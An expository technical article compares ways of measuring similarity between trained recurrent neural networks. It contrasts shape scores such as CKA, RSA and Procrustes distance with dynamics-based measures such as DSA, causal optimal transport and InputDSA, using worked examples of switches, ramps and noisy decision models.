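# When the shape of network states and their dynamics disagree: comparing trained recurrent networks

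## What measures of shape and measures of dynamics compare

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back into one another. Its activity depends on its own earlier activity as well as the current input, which gives it a memory. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on tasks they also give animals, and use the trained networks as models of brain circuits. Researchers often want to know whether two networks trained on the same task, or a network and a brain, do the task in the same way.

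Measures of shape compare how two systems' recorded states lie relative to one another when both systems receive the same inputs, while measures of dynamics compare the rules that carry each state to the next. The two kinds of measure can disagree. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) calls it a false positive when a measure of shape fails to tell apart two systems with different dynamics, and a false negative when it separates two systems whose dynamics match.

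### States, flow fields and a two-state switch

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define a recurrent network by its update rule:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, the list of all the units' activities at time step $t$, and $x_t$ is the input. The state of a 100-unit network is a point in a 100-dimensional space. Applying $F$ repeatedly from a starting state produces a trajectory. If the input stays constant, $F$ assigns a next state to every state, and drawing an arrow from each state towards its next state gives the flow field. The arrows cover the whole space, including regions that the network never enters on any trial.

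A network with a single unit can illustrate the other terms. Let its rule be $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without input, the network has three fixed points, which are states that the rule leaves unchanged. They are 0 and roughly 0.96 and −0.96. A state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.76, then to 0.91, and settles at 0.96, while one that starts at −0.5 settles at −0.96. The two outer points are stable and are called attractors because nearby states move towards them. The point at 0 is unstable because nearby states move away from it. The slope of $F$ at a fixed point determines how fast small deviations grow or shrink. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small deviation doubles with every step, while at ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size with every step.

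This unit works as a switch that stores one bit. An input of −3 lasting one step moves the state from 0.96 to −0.80, past the unstable point, and the state then passes through −0.92 and −0.95 before settling at the lower resting point. A one-step input of −1 only lowers the state to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.96. But a constant input of −1 changes the flow field by removing the upper resting point, so every state ends up close to −1. A description of a flow field therefore has to include the input.

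With many units, the slope becomes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$. Close to a fixed point $h^*$ the network behaves almost linearly:

$$h_t \approx h^* + J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

A fixed point is a saddle if deviations from it shrink along some directions and grow along others. Fixed points can also form a continuous line or ring. If nearby states move towards it, it is called a line attractor or a ring attractor, and it can hold a graded quantity such as a running total or a heading.

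### Four scores for shape

To compare shapes, we collect the first network's states in a matrix $X$, with one column for each unit and one row for each sample (one input condition at one moment). We build $Y$ the same way from the second network. The rows of both matrices must represent the same $n$ samples in the same order, but the networks may have different numbers of units. We then subtract each column's mean from that column.

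Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares the inner products between pairs of samples in the two networks. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of samples in the first network, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. The numerator is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. CKA is 1 when the matrices are proportional.

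Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares tables, but their entries are dissimilarities. The analyst picks a dissimilarity $d$, computes $D_X(i,j) = d(x_i, x_j)$ for every pair of samples in the first network and $D_Y$ likewise in the second, and correlates the entries above the diagonal. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that comparing dissimilarities removes the need to match units between the two systems. The correlation is traditionally Spearman's, which uses only the ranks of the entries. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA leaves the choice of dissimilarity and statistic to the analyst, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance specify both.

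Orthogonal Procrustes distance skips the tables. It turns one set of states onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give it with its closed form:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices $Q$, that is, rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

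Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, allows far more freedom. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the samples, then for a further pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

with $p$ the number of units in the smaller network. Many directions in a network's state space carry little besides noise, and plain CCA counts them as fully as the rest. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore first keep only the leading directions of each network, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and run CCA on those.

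### Which transformations leave the scores alone

Rotating or reflecting one network's states changes none of these scores, except that it generally changes RSA when the dissimilarity is one minus the correlation across units. RSA with Euclidean distance is unaffected. Multiplying all the states by one factor does not change CKA, CCA, SVCCA, or RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks, but it does change Procrustes distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that the angular version of Procrustes distance, which is the angle that remains between the two sets of states after the best rotation, does not depend on scale. Centring the columns removes the effect of shifting the states.

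The scores respond differently to stretching. Suppose the first network places four samples at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and the second triples the first coordinate, giving (±3, ±1). CCA is still 1, because a linear map can undo the stretch. For linear CKA, the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160 and the denominator is √32 × √1312, or about 205, so the score is 0.78. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives 0.87. The Procrustes distance is 4, and the angular version is about 27 degrees. SVCCA also gives 1, but only because its cutoff keeps both directions.

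Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore stretching. This is reasonable, because multiplying one layer's activities by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues answered with two objections. First, when a layer has at least as many units as there are samples, an invertible linear map can turn almost any arrangement of samples into any other, so every score that ignores such maps gives the same value for all of them. Second, training is sensitive to stretching. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores stretching discards that regularity. The first objection is weaker for recurrent networks because each time step adds another sample, although samples from neighbouring time steps tend to be nearly identical.

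Measures that ignore rotation can also miss differences in how units specialise, because a rotation mixes the units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, and in one condition added a penalty that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 runs per condition, mean similarity to the ordinary networks was almost the same with the penalty as without it, with CKA at 0.976 in both cases and RSA at 0.961 against 0.958. Yet the specialised networks were less accurate under strong blur, at 0.282 against 0.318, and their units fed more selectively into paths for single digits. Matching shapes can therefore leave the mechanism undetermined even in networks like these, which have no recurrent dynamics.

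Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the usual CKA, RSA and CCA scores violate the triangle inequality, so two networks can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. This undermines clustering and matters mostly for studies of many networks. Procrustes distance is a true metric, and taking the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation turns CCA into one.

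### Why the order of time drops out

Take the rows of $X$ and put them in a new order, and put the rows of $Y$ in the same new order. In matrix terms, multiply both from the left by a permutation matrix $P$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

$$(PX)^\top (PY) = X^\top P^\top P\,Y = X^\top Y,$$

and in the same way $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ stay as they were. Linear CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA depend on the data only through these three products. So does SVCCA, whose leading directions come from $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. In RSA the reordering moves the entries of both tables to the same new places, and the correlation pairs up the same numbers as before. Not one of the scores changes.

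Shape measures ignore the order in which states occur, which is a serious omission when comparing recurrent networks. Suppose the state halves at every step in each of two networks ($s$, $s/2$, $s/4$, $s/8$). Reversing both recordings gives the recordings of two networks whose states double at every step. The origin is an attractor for the first pair and a repeller for the second, yet every shape score is the same for both pairs. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) describes CKA and Procrustes distance as treating dynamics as static traces.

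However, reordering only one of the two recordings would break the pairing of their rows and normally change the score. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) notes that RSA assumes independent samples, even though a dynamical system is defined by how each state depends on the last. It adds that comparing trials aligned in time can still pick up some temporal structure implicitly. Two networks with different dynamics will often produce different trajectories, and then their shapes differ too. When the trajectories happen to match, a measure of shape can miss the difference in dynamics.

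### The same dynamics under other labels

The opposite mismatch is easy to build from the switch. Replace its state $h$ by $k = e^h$, which is smooth and reversible. With no input, the rule for $k$ works out as

$$k_t = \exp\!\left(\frac{k_{t-1}^4 - 1}{k_{t-1}^4 + 1}\right).$$

It looks nothing like the old one, but it behaves the same way. It still has three fixed points, now at 0.38, 1 and 2.61, and the middle one is unstable. The slopes at these points are still 0.17, 2 and 0.17. Every trajectory of the first switch has a counterpart in the second that reaches the matching state at the same step. But the fixed points, which used to be evenly spaced with gaps of 0.96, now have gaps of 0.62 and 1.61. Linear CKA between the two sets of three points is 0.94, and it drops to 0.79 with the stronger bend $k = e^{3h}$.

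The general notion behind the example is conjugacy. Write $f$ and $g$ for the update rules of two systems with their inputs held constant, and $\varphi$ for a relabelling that assigns to each state of the first system one state of the second, continuously and reversibly. (Papers usually write $h$ for the relabelling; $\varphi$ avoids a clash with the state.) The systems are conjugate if

$$\varphi \circ f = g \circ \varphi, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varphi(f(x)) = g(\varphi(x)) \ \text{ for every state } x.$$

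*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) explains that when two systems are topologically conjugate, running the first system, $f$, for one step and then relabelling its state with $\varphi$ gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second system, $g$, for one step. Repeating the step extends the match to whole trajectories. The relabelling takes fixed points to fixed points, because if $f(x^*) = x^*$ then $g(\varphi(x^*)) = \varphi(f(x^*)) = \varphi(x^*)$. It also preserves their stability, because $\varphi$ and its inverse are both continuous.

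This definition does not involve distance. Rotations and stretches are the simplest relabellings, so CCA's invariance to stretching has some merit for comparing dynamics, but CCA is invariant only to linear maps, and a bend will lower it. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. All distances and angles along the sheet are identical, but the dissimilarity under Procrustes distance or CKA will be large because both measure straight through the surrounding space.

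Conjugacy keeps the clock: matching trajectories stay in step. An oscillator with a period of one second is therefore not conjugate to one with a period of two, even if both run around the same circle. For many purposes that is too strict, and Chen and colleagues work with a weaker relation, smooth orbital equivalence. In continuous time, with rules $\dot x = f(x)$ and $\dot y = g(y)$, it requires a smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse such that

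$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x}\,f(x) = c(x)\,g(\varphi(x)), \qquad c(x) > 0.$$

The left side is the first system's arrow at $x$, mapped into the second system's space. It must point the same way as the second system's arrow at that location but may differ in length, so the two systems can follow matching paths at different speeds. Setting $c(x) = 1$ everywhere makes the speeds match too. Chen and colleagues train a neural network to find $\varphi$ and score the remaining mismatch in direction.

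Requiring a relabelling to be smooth in both directions is stricter than requiring it to be continuous in both directions. Decay at rate 1, $\dot x = -x$, and decay at rate 5, $\dot y = -5y$, are conjugate through the continuous relabelling $y = x^5$. Its inverse, the fifth root, has infinite slope at zero, and no relabelling that is smooth in both directions makes the two systems conjugate. If a comparison should take into account the rates at which networks settle, continuity alone is too weak a requirement.

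### Comparing the rules themselves

In practice the relabelling is unknown, and there are infinitely many candidates. One way round this is to compare a summary that relabelling doesn't change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this with graphs of fixed points when they compared thousands of trained networks. They held the input constant, with its time-varying parts set to zero, and searched numerically for states with $h^* \approx F(h^*, x^*)$, counting very slow points as fixed. They then started the network a small distance from each fixed point, 100 times, and recorded which fixed point it reached. This gives a directed graph of fixed points, with a transition probability on each link. In the switch's graph, each outer node links only to itself, and half the runs from the middle node go to each side. The relabelled switch has the same graph. To compare two networks, they ordered each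 network's nodes by its output and took the Euclidean distance between the two tables of probabilities. This requires equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the networks that differed, less than 10% of the population on the memory task. Stretching or bending can also change the probabilities at a saddle, because equal small pushes in one space are unequal in the other, though the pattern of links stays the same. The search also requires the rule $F$, which nobody has for a brain.

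Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, needs only recordings. Ostrow and colleagues stack each state with a number of earlier states, which helps to recover dynamics that a single snapshot leaves out, reduce these stacks to a few leading coordinates, and fit by regression a matrix $A$ that predicts the coordinates at the next step. A linear rule in enough such coordinates can approximate a nonlinear rule in the original ones. They then compare the two fitted matrices after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

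$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\|A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\|_F$$

If $\dot x = Ax$ and $y = Cx$, then $\dot y = C\dot x = CAx = CAC^{-1}y$, so the matrix that governs $y$ is $CAC^{-1}$. When $C$ is a rotation, $CAC^{-1}$ turns both the arrows and their positions, while $CA$ turns each arrow without moving it. For example, let $A = -I$, so that all arrows point at the origin, and let $C = -I$, a half turn of the plane. Then $CAC^{-1} = -I$ and the origin remains stable, but $CA = I$, which makes every arrow point outwards and the origin unstable.

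The transformation also preserves the eigenvalues of $A$, which encode how fast patterns grow, fade or oscillate, so DSA is sensitive to speed. It is also sensitive to noise, because it can use single trials, in which the way a random disturbance grows or dies out carries information about the rule. Most measures of shape average over repeated trials first. The analyst must choose the number of past states and the number of coordinates, though a later version in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) automates the second choice. Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as an approximate measure of conjugacy, but Godara and colleagues show that a match up to rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

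Like the measures of shape, DSA depends on which states the experiment visited, because it fits its rule to recordings of those states. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* points out that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are all applied to a set of conditions that has already been chosen. The table shows how each comparison responds, assuming centred data and, for RSA, Euclidean distances with rank correlation. "Yes" means that the score changes.

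| Change | CKA, RSA | Procrustes | CCA, SVCCA | Fixed-point graph | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate one network's states | No | No | No | No | No |
| Enlarge them all by one factor | No | Yes; angular version no | No | No | No |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Yes | Yes | No, if SVCCA keeps the same directions | Links no; probabilities may shift | Possibly, through the choice of coordinates |
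| Bend them nonlinearly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Links no; probabilities may shift | Depends on the fit |
| Reorder both recordings in the same way | No | No | No | Uses no recordings | Yes |
| Slow one network down on the same path | Yes, if rows match by clock time | Yes, if rows match by clock time | Yes, if rows match by clock time | No | Yes |
| Add noise to single trials | Little, after averaging | Little, after averaging | Little, after averaging | No; uses the noiseless rule | Yes |
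| Alter the rule where no trial went | No | No | No | Yes, if it affects fixed points or the paths between them | No |

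## Three decision networks with the same average trajectories

Two networks with different rules can follow the same path if their inputs make up the difference. Take a single unit whose activity $x$ starts at 0 and changes in continuous time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x + u(t).$$

The coefficient $a$ is the recurrent part of the rule, since it sets how the unit's activity affects its own rate of change, and $u(t)$ is the input. Suppose a recording shows the steady ramp $x(t) = t$. Its slope is always 1, so the input must have been $u(t) = 1 - at$. Any value of $a$ can therefore produce the ramp, given the right input. With $a = 0$, the input is constant at 1. With $a = -1$, activity decays, so the input has to grow as $1 + t$. With $a = 1$, activity drives its own growth, so the input has to fall as $1 - t$.

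All three recordings contain the same numbers, so every shape score rates the units as identical. Now suppose we nudge the activity by $d$ at time 0 and leave the input unchanged. The input cancels when we subtract the undisturbed path, so only $a$ determines how the nudge grows or shrinks. At time 1 it is still $d$ for $a = 0$, but 0.37$d$ for $a = -1$ and 2.72$d$ for $a = 1$. If the unit makes decisions by adding up evidence, this difference changes how much early evidence affects its choices. A brief piece of evidence at time 0 counts as much as the same evidence at time 1 when $a = 0$, about a third as much when $a = -1$, and nearly three times as much when $a = 1$.

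### A switch, a line attractor and a single stable point

Ostrow and colleagues studied the same problem in two dimensions. They took three existing models of perceptual decision-making, a task in which an animal weighs noisy sensory evidence for two options and picks one. One model is a switch with two stable states:

$$\dot x_1 = -p\,x_1^3 + q\,x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -r\,x_2 + u,$$

plus noise. The input $u$ is 0.1 in one condition and −0.1 in the other, and it pushes the state towards one of the two resting points. Ostrow and colleagues drew $p$ between 3 and 5, $q$ between 4 and 7, and $r$ between 2 and 4. With the middle values and no input, the resting points are at $x_1 = \pm 1.17$, and between them, at the origin, is a saddle.

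The other two models are linear, $\dot x = Ax + \hat u$, again with noise:

$$A_{\text{line}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{point}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without input, the line attractor consists of all states with $x_2 = 0$. The last model has a single stable point at the origin, so the effect of past input gradually fades. Over 0.2 time units, a small deviation from the origin along $x_1$ triples in the switch (again with the middle values), stays the same in the line attractor, and shrinks by a tenth in the model with one stable point.

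To make the averages coincide, Ostrow and colleagues first simulated the switch and computed its mean trajectory $\bar y_t$ for each condition. At every time step of length $\Delta$ they then gave the linear models the input

$$\hat u_t = -A\bar x_t + \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\bar y_{t+1} - \bar x_t\right),$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the linear model's own average. The first term cancels the effect of the recurrence on the average, and the second supplies the step that the switch took. The condition average is therefore $\bar y_{t+1}$ whatever $A$ is. But all trials of a condition receive the same input, and a single trial's deviation from the average, $\delta_t = x_t - \bar x_t$, still follows the model's own rule:

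$$\delta_{t+1} = (I + \Delta A)\,\delta_t + \text{noise}.$$

They simulated 100 networks of each class, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. They computed Procrustes distances between the condition averages and ran DSA on the single trials with a rank of 50 and 100 delays, which cover one unit of time at their step size of 0.01. They then drew a map from each table of distances, placing similar networks close together. The three classes overlapped on the Procrustes map but formed separate groups on the DSA map.

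The Procrustes result was certain in advance because the averages were equal by design. DSA also had an advantage unrelated to how it compares dynamics, because it received the single trials. If it had received only the averages, the data from all three classes would have been identical, and no measure could have separated them. The experiment shows that averaging removed the difference between the models. To test whether comparing shapes is also at fault, we have to give a measure of shape the trial-to-trial variation.

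### Comparing the spread between trials

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) extended Procrustes distance in this way in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*. They describe a network's response to each input as a probability distribution, usually summarised by its mean and covariance. The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies from trial to trial and which units vary together. Their stochastic shape distance uses the single rotation that best aligns the means and covariances of two networks across all inputs.

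Duong and colleagues tested the stochastic distance on 99 artificial networks with two units and five inputs. The mean responses were the same in every network and lay along a straight line. The networks differed only in the size of their noise, which took nine values, and in the correlation between the two units' noise, which took eleven. Each network's states were then rotated at random. CKA, RSA and CCA could not recover how the networks differed. The stochastic distance recovered the full nine-by-eleven grid when it used both means and covariances, but failed when it used covariances alone. This is because a quarter turn maps a cloud of responses with positive correlation onto one with negative correlation, and the error is detectable only from the means, which the turn misaligns.

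These networks have no dynamics. To apply the distance to trajectories, an analyst can treat each time point as a separate input condition. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, did this in two examples and could separate recurrent from external contributions to noisy dynamics. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, write the distance between two networks with mean trajectories $m_x, m_y$ and covariances $P_x, P_y$ as

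$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\sum_{t}\Big\{(2-\alpha)\,\|m_x(t) - Q\,m_y(t)\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{B}^2\big(P_x(t),\,Q P_y(t) Q^\top\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the covariances. At $\alpha = 0$ only the means count, so the result is the Procrustes distance up to a constant factor. The Bures distance $\mathcal{B}$ measures how far apart two covariance matrices are. For a single unit, it is the difference between the two standard deviations.

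The covariance helps because a shared input does not affect it. For a linear network with update matrix $A$, input $b(t)$ and noise that enters through a matrix $\Sigma$, the mean and the covariance follow

$$m(t) = A\,m(t-1) + b(t), \qquad P(t) = A\,P(t-1)\,A^\top + \Sigma\Sigma^\top.$$

A change in $b$ can offset any change in $A$ in the equation for the mean, but not in the equation for the covariance, which does not contain $b$. If we add noise of unit strength to the three ramp units, the variance at time 1 is 0.43 for the leaky unit, 1 for the unit with $a = 0$ and 3.19 for the unstable unit, although their averages are the same. A comparison of shapes can therefore detect the difference in recurrence if it includes the spread of states around the average.

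This works only if the networks have the same noise, because a change in $\Sigma$ can offset a change in $A$. In the ramp units, a noise variance of $1 - 2at$ per unit of time makes the variance of the activity equal to $t$ for every $a$, as long as the noise variance is not negative. For $a = 1$, it reaches zero at $t = 0.5$. After that the offset is impossible, because the existing deviations grow too fast even without noise. Units that damp their deviations do not have this limit, because noise can always be added.

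Nejatbakhsh and colleagues extended the three decision models by taking the means and covariances of a slightly different switch and tuning both the input and the noise of the two linear models to match them. Judging by the ramp units, matching is easier when it starts from the model that amplifies deviations. Neither Procrustes distance nor stochastic shape distance distinguished the three models.

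### Comparing whole noisy trajectories

The tuned models still differ in how a deviation from the average at one moment relates to a later deviation. Suppose that, in the ramp units with matched variance, activity is above average at time 0.25 on some trial. At time 0.5, the expected excess is 0.78 times as large for the leaky unit, unchanged for $a = 0$, and 1.28 times as large for the unstable unit. These factors equal $e^{a/4}$ and do not depend on the strength of the noise, provided that the noise is independent across time. Stochastic shape distance does not use this information because it treats each time point separately.

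Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore proposed a distance based on causal optimal transport. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to turn one probability distribution into another, where the cost depends on how far the probability has to move. Here the distributions are over entire trajectories. For a network with $N$ units and $T$ time points, they stack all the activities of a trial into one vector and compute its $NT \times NT$ covariance matrix $C$, which includes the covariances between different times. They then factor it as $C = LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular. Each block of columns in $L$ gives the effect of the noise that arrives at one time step on the activity at that step and all later ones. The distance is

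$$d^2 = \min_{Q,\,R_1,\dots,R_T}\Big\{(2-\alpha)\sum_t\|m_x(t) - Q\,m_y(t)\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|L_x - (I_T\otimes Q)\,L_y\,\mathrm{diag}(R_1,\dots,R_T)\big\|_F^2\Big\}.$$

The term $I_T \otimes Q$ applies the same rotation $Q$ to the states at every time step, and each $R_t$ rotates the noise at step $t$. The distance is causal because noise from one step cannot replace noise from another.

A two-step example shows why this restriction matters. One neuron takes a small random value at step 1, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and at step 2 scales it up to a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A second neuron is silent at step 1 and takes a random value with standard deviation $\sigma$ at step 2. The first neuron's final value is already fixed at step 1, while the second neuron's is still open. For $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Procrustes distance is 0. Stochastic shape distance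 is 0.5, and so is ordinary optimal transport, which may move noise between steps. Both shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$. The causal distance is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$, or 2.18, and stays large however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues print $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$, but the factor $L_x$ in their derivation does not reproduce the covariance matrix. The slip does not affect their conclusion.)

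They compared the four measures in several further experiments. Two of these experiments used a single unit whose activity depends on its previous value through a coefficient of size $a$, plus noise. In one, they varied $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and adjusted the noise to keep the variance at 1. In the other, they held $a$ at 0.3 and varied the noise level.

Another experiment modelled the motor cortex, where activity that prepares a movement can build up without causing one. The first system accumulated an input along a preparatory direction, then rotated its state by 90 degrees onto the direction that drives the movement. The second system contained only the movement signal. All four measures distinguished the two systems when preparatory activity was strong, so the interesting case is when it becomes weak.

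The last experiment used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image over many small steps, guided by a text prompt. For each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", the researchers recorded three sets of 60 trajectories per version and reduced the states to ten dimensions. The table shows which measures detected the difference in each experiment.

| Difference between the systems | Procrustes | Stochastic shape distance | DSA | Causal optimal transport |
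|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decision models with matched means and covariances | No | No | Yes, with the best settings | Yes |
| One unit, different coefficient, same variance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One unit, same coefficient, different noise level | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Movement with very weak preparation, or with none | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Image generation from different prompts | No | Yes | No | Yes |

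Causal optimal transport detects the difference in every row, but it is not necessarily the best measure of dynamics. In the third row, the networks follow the same rule and differ only in their noise. Stronger noise in a linear system does not change the matrix that best predicts the next state, so DSA correctly reports a match if the goal is to test whether the networks have the same recurrence. By that standard, causal optimal transport gives a false negative. It also allows only rotations and reflections of the state space, so it would treat a network and a stretched copy of it as different.

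The image models are harder to judge because one trained network produces the images for all prompts and takes the prompt as an input, so it is debatable whether two prompts count as two different dynamics. The failure of Procrustes distance is easier to explain, because when the researchers decoded the average trajectory for each prompt into an image, the images were largely indistinguishable, even though single trajectories produced recognisable birds and cars.

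DSA's success in the first row also depends on its settings. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tried a grid of delays and ranks, and DSA separated the three decision models under some combinations but not others. They reported the best combination, which they could identify because they knew the right answer. Causal optimal transport has no delays or rank to choose, but it needs many trials to estimate a covariance matrix that, with 100 units and 100 time points, has about 50 million distinct entries. The method also uses only means and covariances, which describe a Gaussian process completely but can miss differences between other processes, and a switch whose trials split between two resting points is far from Gaussian.

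Causal optimal transport is a geometric measure, a Procrustes distance with more data, and it separates the three decision models. Other measures failed to separate them because they averaged over trials and, once the noise was tuned as well, because they ignored the links between time points, not because they were geometric.

### What an unknown input leaves open

Even a complete record of the noisy activity may not determine the recurrence. The simplest case is a constant input. The equation $\dot x = -x + 5$ can describe a unit that rests at 0 without input and receives an input of 5. Written as $\dot x = -(x - 5)$, the same equation can describe a unit that rests at 5 without any input. Deviations from 5 shrink at the same rate in both cases, so we can use them to measure how stable the resting point is, but not to tell whether it comes from the network or its input.

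Inputs that vary from trial to trial cause a more serious problem. So far the noise at each moment has been independent of the noise before it. But the variable input to a brain area usually comes from another area with dynamics of its own. Let the recorded activity $x$ receive a signal $e$ from upstream:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda_2\,x_t + e_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = \lambda_1\,e_t + w_t,$$

where $w$ is independent noise and both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. Once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, the correlation between successive values of $x$ is

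$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{1 + \lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

Swapping $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ does not change this. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation is 0.94 whichever area has the slower dynamics. The swap leaves every statistical property of $x$ unchanged, because $x$ depends on $w$ through the two coefficients symmetrically. So neither DSA nor causal optimal transport can determine from $x$ alone whether the long memory belongs to the recorded area or to the one upstream. A recording of $e$ would show which area has it, but a recording of $w$ would not, because the path from $w$ to $x$ still involves both coefficients.

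Researchers who study artificial networks can usually avoid this problem because they know the inputs and can nudge the state directly and watch what happens. Researchers who work with brain recordings need at least a good estimate of the input.

### Fitting the input and the recurrence separately

DSA does not use the input, which can also make identical networks look different. Suppose two copies of the leaky unit $\dot x = -x + u$ receive sine waves with periods of one and two seconds. After a short while, each unit oscillates with the period of its input. A next-step rule fitted to the recordings will reproduce those oscillations, so the two units will have different dynamics according to DSA even though their recurrence is the same.

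Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, deal with this by fitting two matrices to the recorded states and inputs:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,u_t.$$

As in DSA, $x$ can include delayed states. The matrix $A$ describes the recurrence, and $B$ describes how the input enters. To compare two systems, they form for each the matrix

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^{T-1}B\end{pmatrix},$$

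whose blocks give the effect of a brief input pulse right away, one step later, two steps later and so on. They find the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings $CK_1$ closest to $K_2$. This is an ordinary Procrustes problem with a direct solution, whereas DSA has to search for its rotation step by step. With that $C$ they can then compute separate distances for the recurrence, $\|CA_1C^\top - A_2\|_F$, and for the input, $\|CB_1 - B_2\|_F$.

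If we know the input, we can tell the ramp units apart, provided the fit has no constant drift term. Fitting $\dot x = \alpha x + \beta u$ to $x = t$ and $u = 1 - at$ then has only one solution, $\alpha = a$ and $\beta = 1$. With a drift term, $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$ and a drift of 1 reproduce the ramp just as well for every $a$. Ruling out such alternatives requires an input that varies in more ways than a straight ramp does.

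When only some of the units are recorded, an input can reach the unrecorded units first and affect the recorded ones several steps later. A simple regression then attributes part of the recurrence to $B$. Huang and colleagues reduce this error with subspace identification, a method from control theory that uses past inputs and activity to estimate the hidden state before fitting the two matrices.

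They tested the method on simulated 20-unit networks, recording only two dimensions of each. Two choices of recurrence and two choices of input matrix gave four systems, and they ran each four times with different inputs. They then scored how well the distances grouped the runs that shared a matrix, with 1 as the best score. In a sample set of runs, the scores for the recurrence were 0.60 when the fit ignored the input, 0.68 with simple regression on the input and 0.94 with subspace identification. For the input matrix, the scores were 0.19 with simple regression and 0.83 with subspace identification. The advantage of subspace identification held across 100 repetitions.

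The true input to a brain area is rarely available, so Huang and colleagues also tested how much a substitute would matter. They trained recurrent networks on a reaching task, compared their dynamics at 20 points during training, and repeated the comparison with other signals in place of the true input, including the networks' own actions and the position of the limb. The distances between recurrences correlated strongly with those computed from the true input, even when the substitute was random numbers. The estimate of the recurrence evidently depended little on the input in this task, so the result is not evidence that a poor substitute would suffice where input and recurrence offset each other, as in the three decision models. The distances between input matrices were more sensitive to the choice of substitute.

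Analysing recurrence and input separately can show where networks differ. Huang and colleagues trained 15 networks by reinforcement learning to act as flies that follow an odour to its source. The five best succeeded in 20% to 65% of the test episodes, and the five worst never succeeded. The two groups did not differ significantly in their recurrence, but the successful networks resembled one another in how input entered them and differed in this from the unsuccessful ones.

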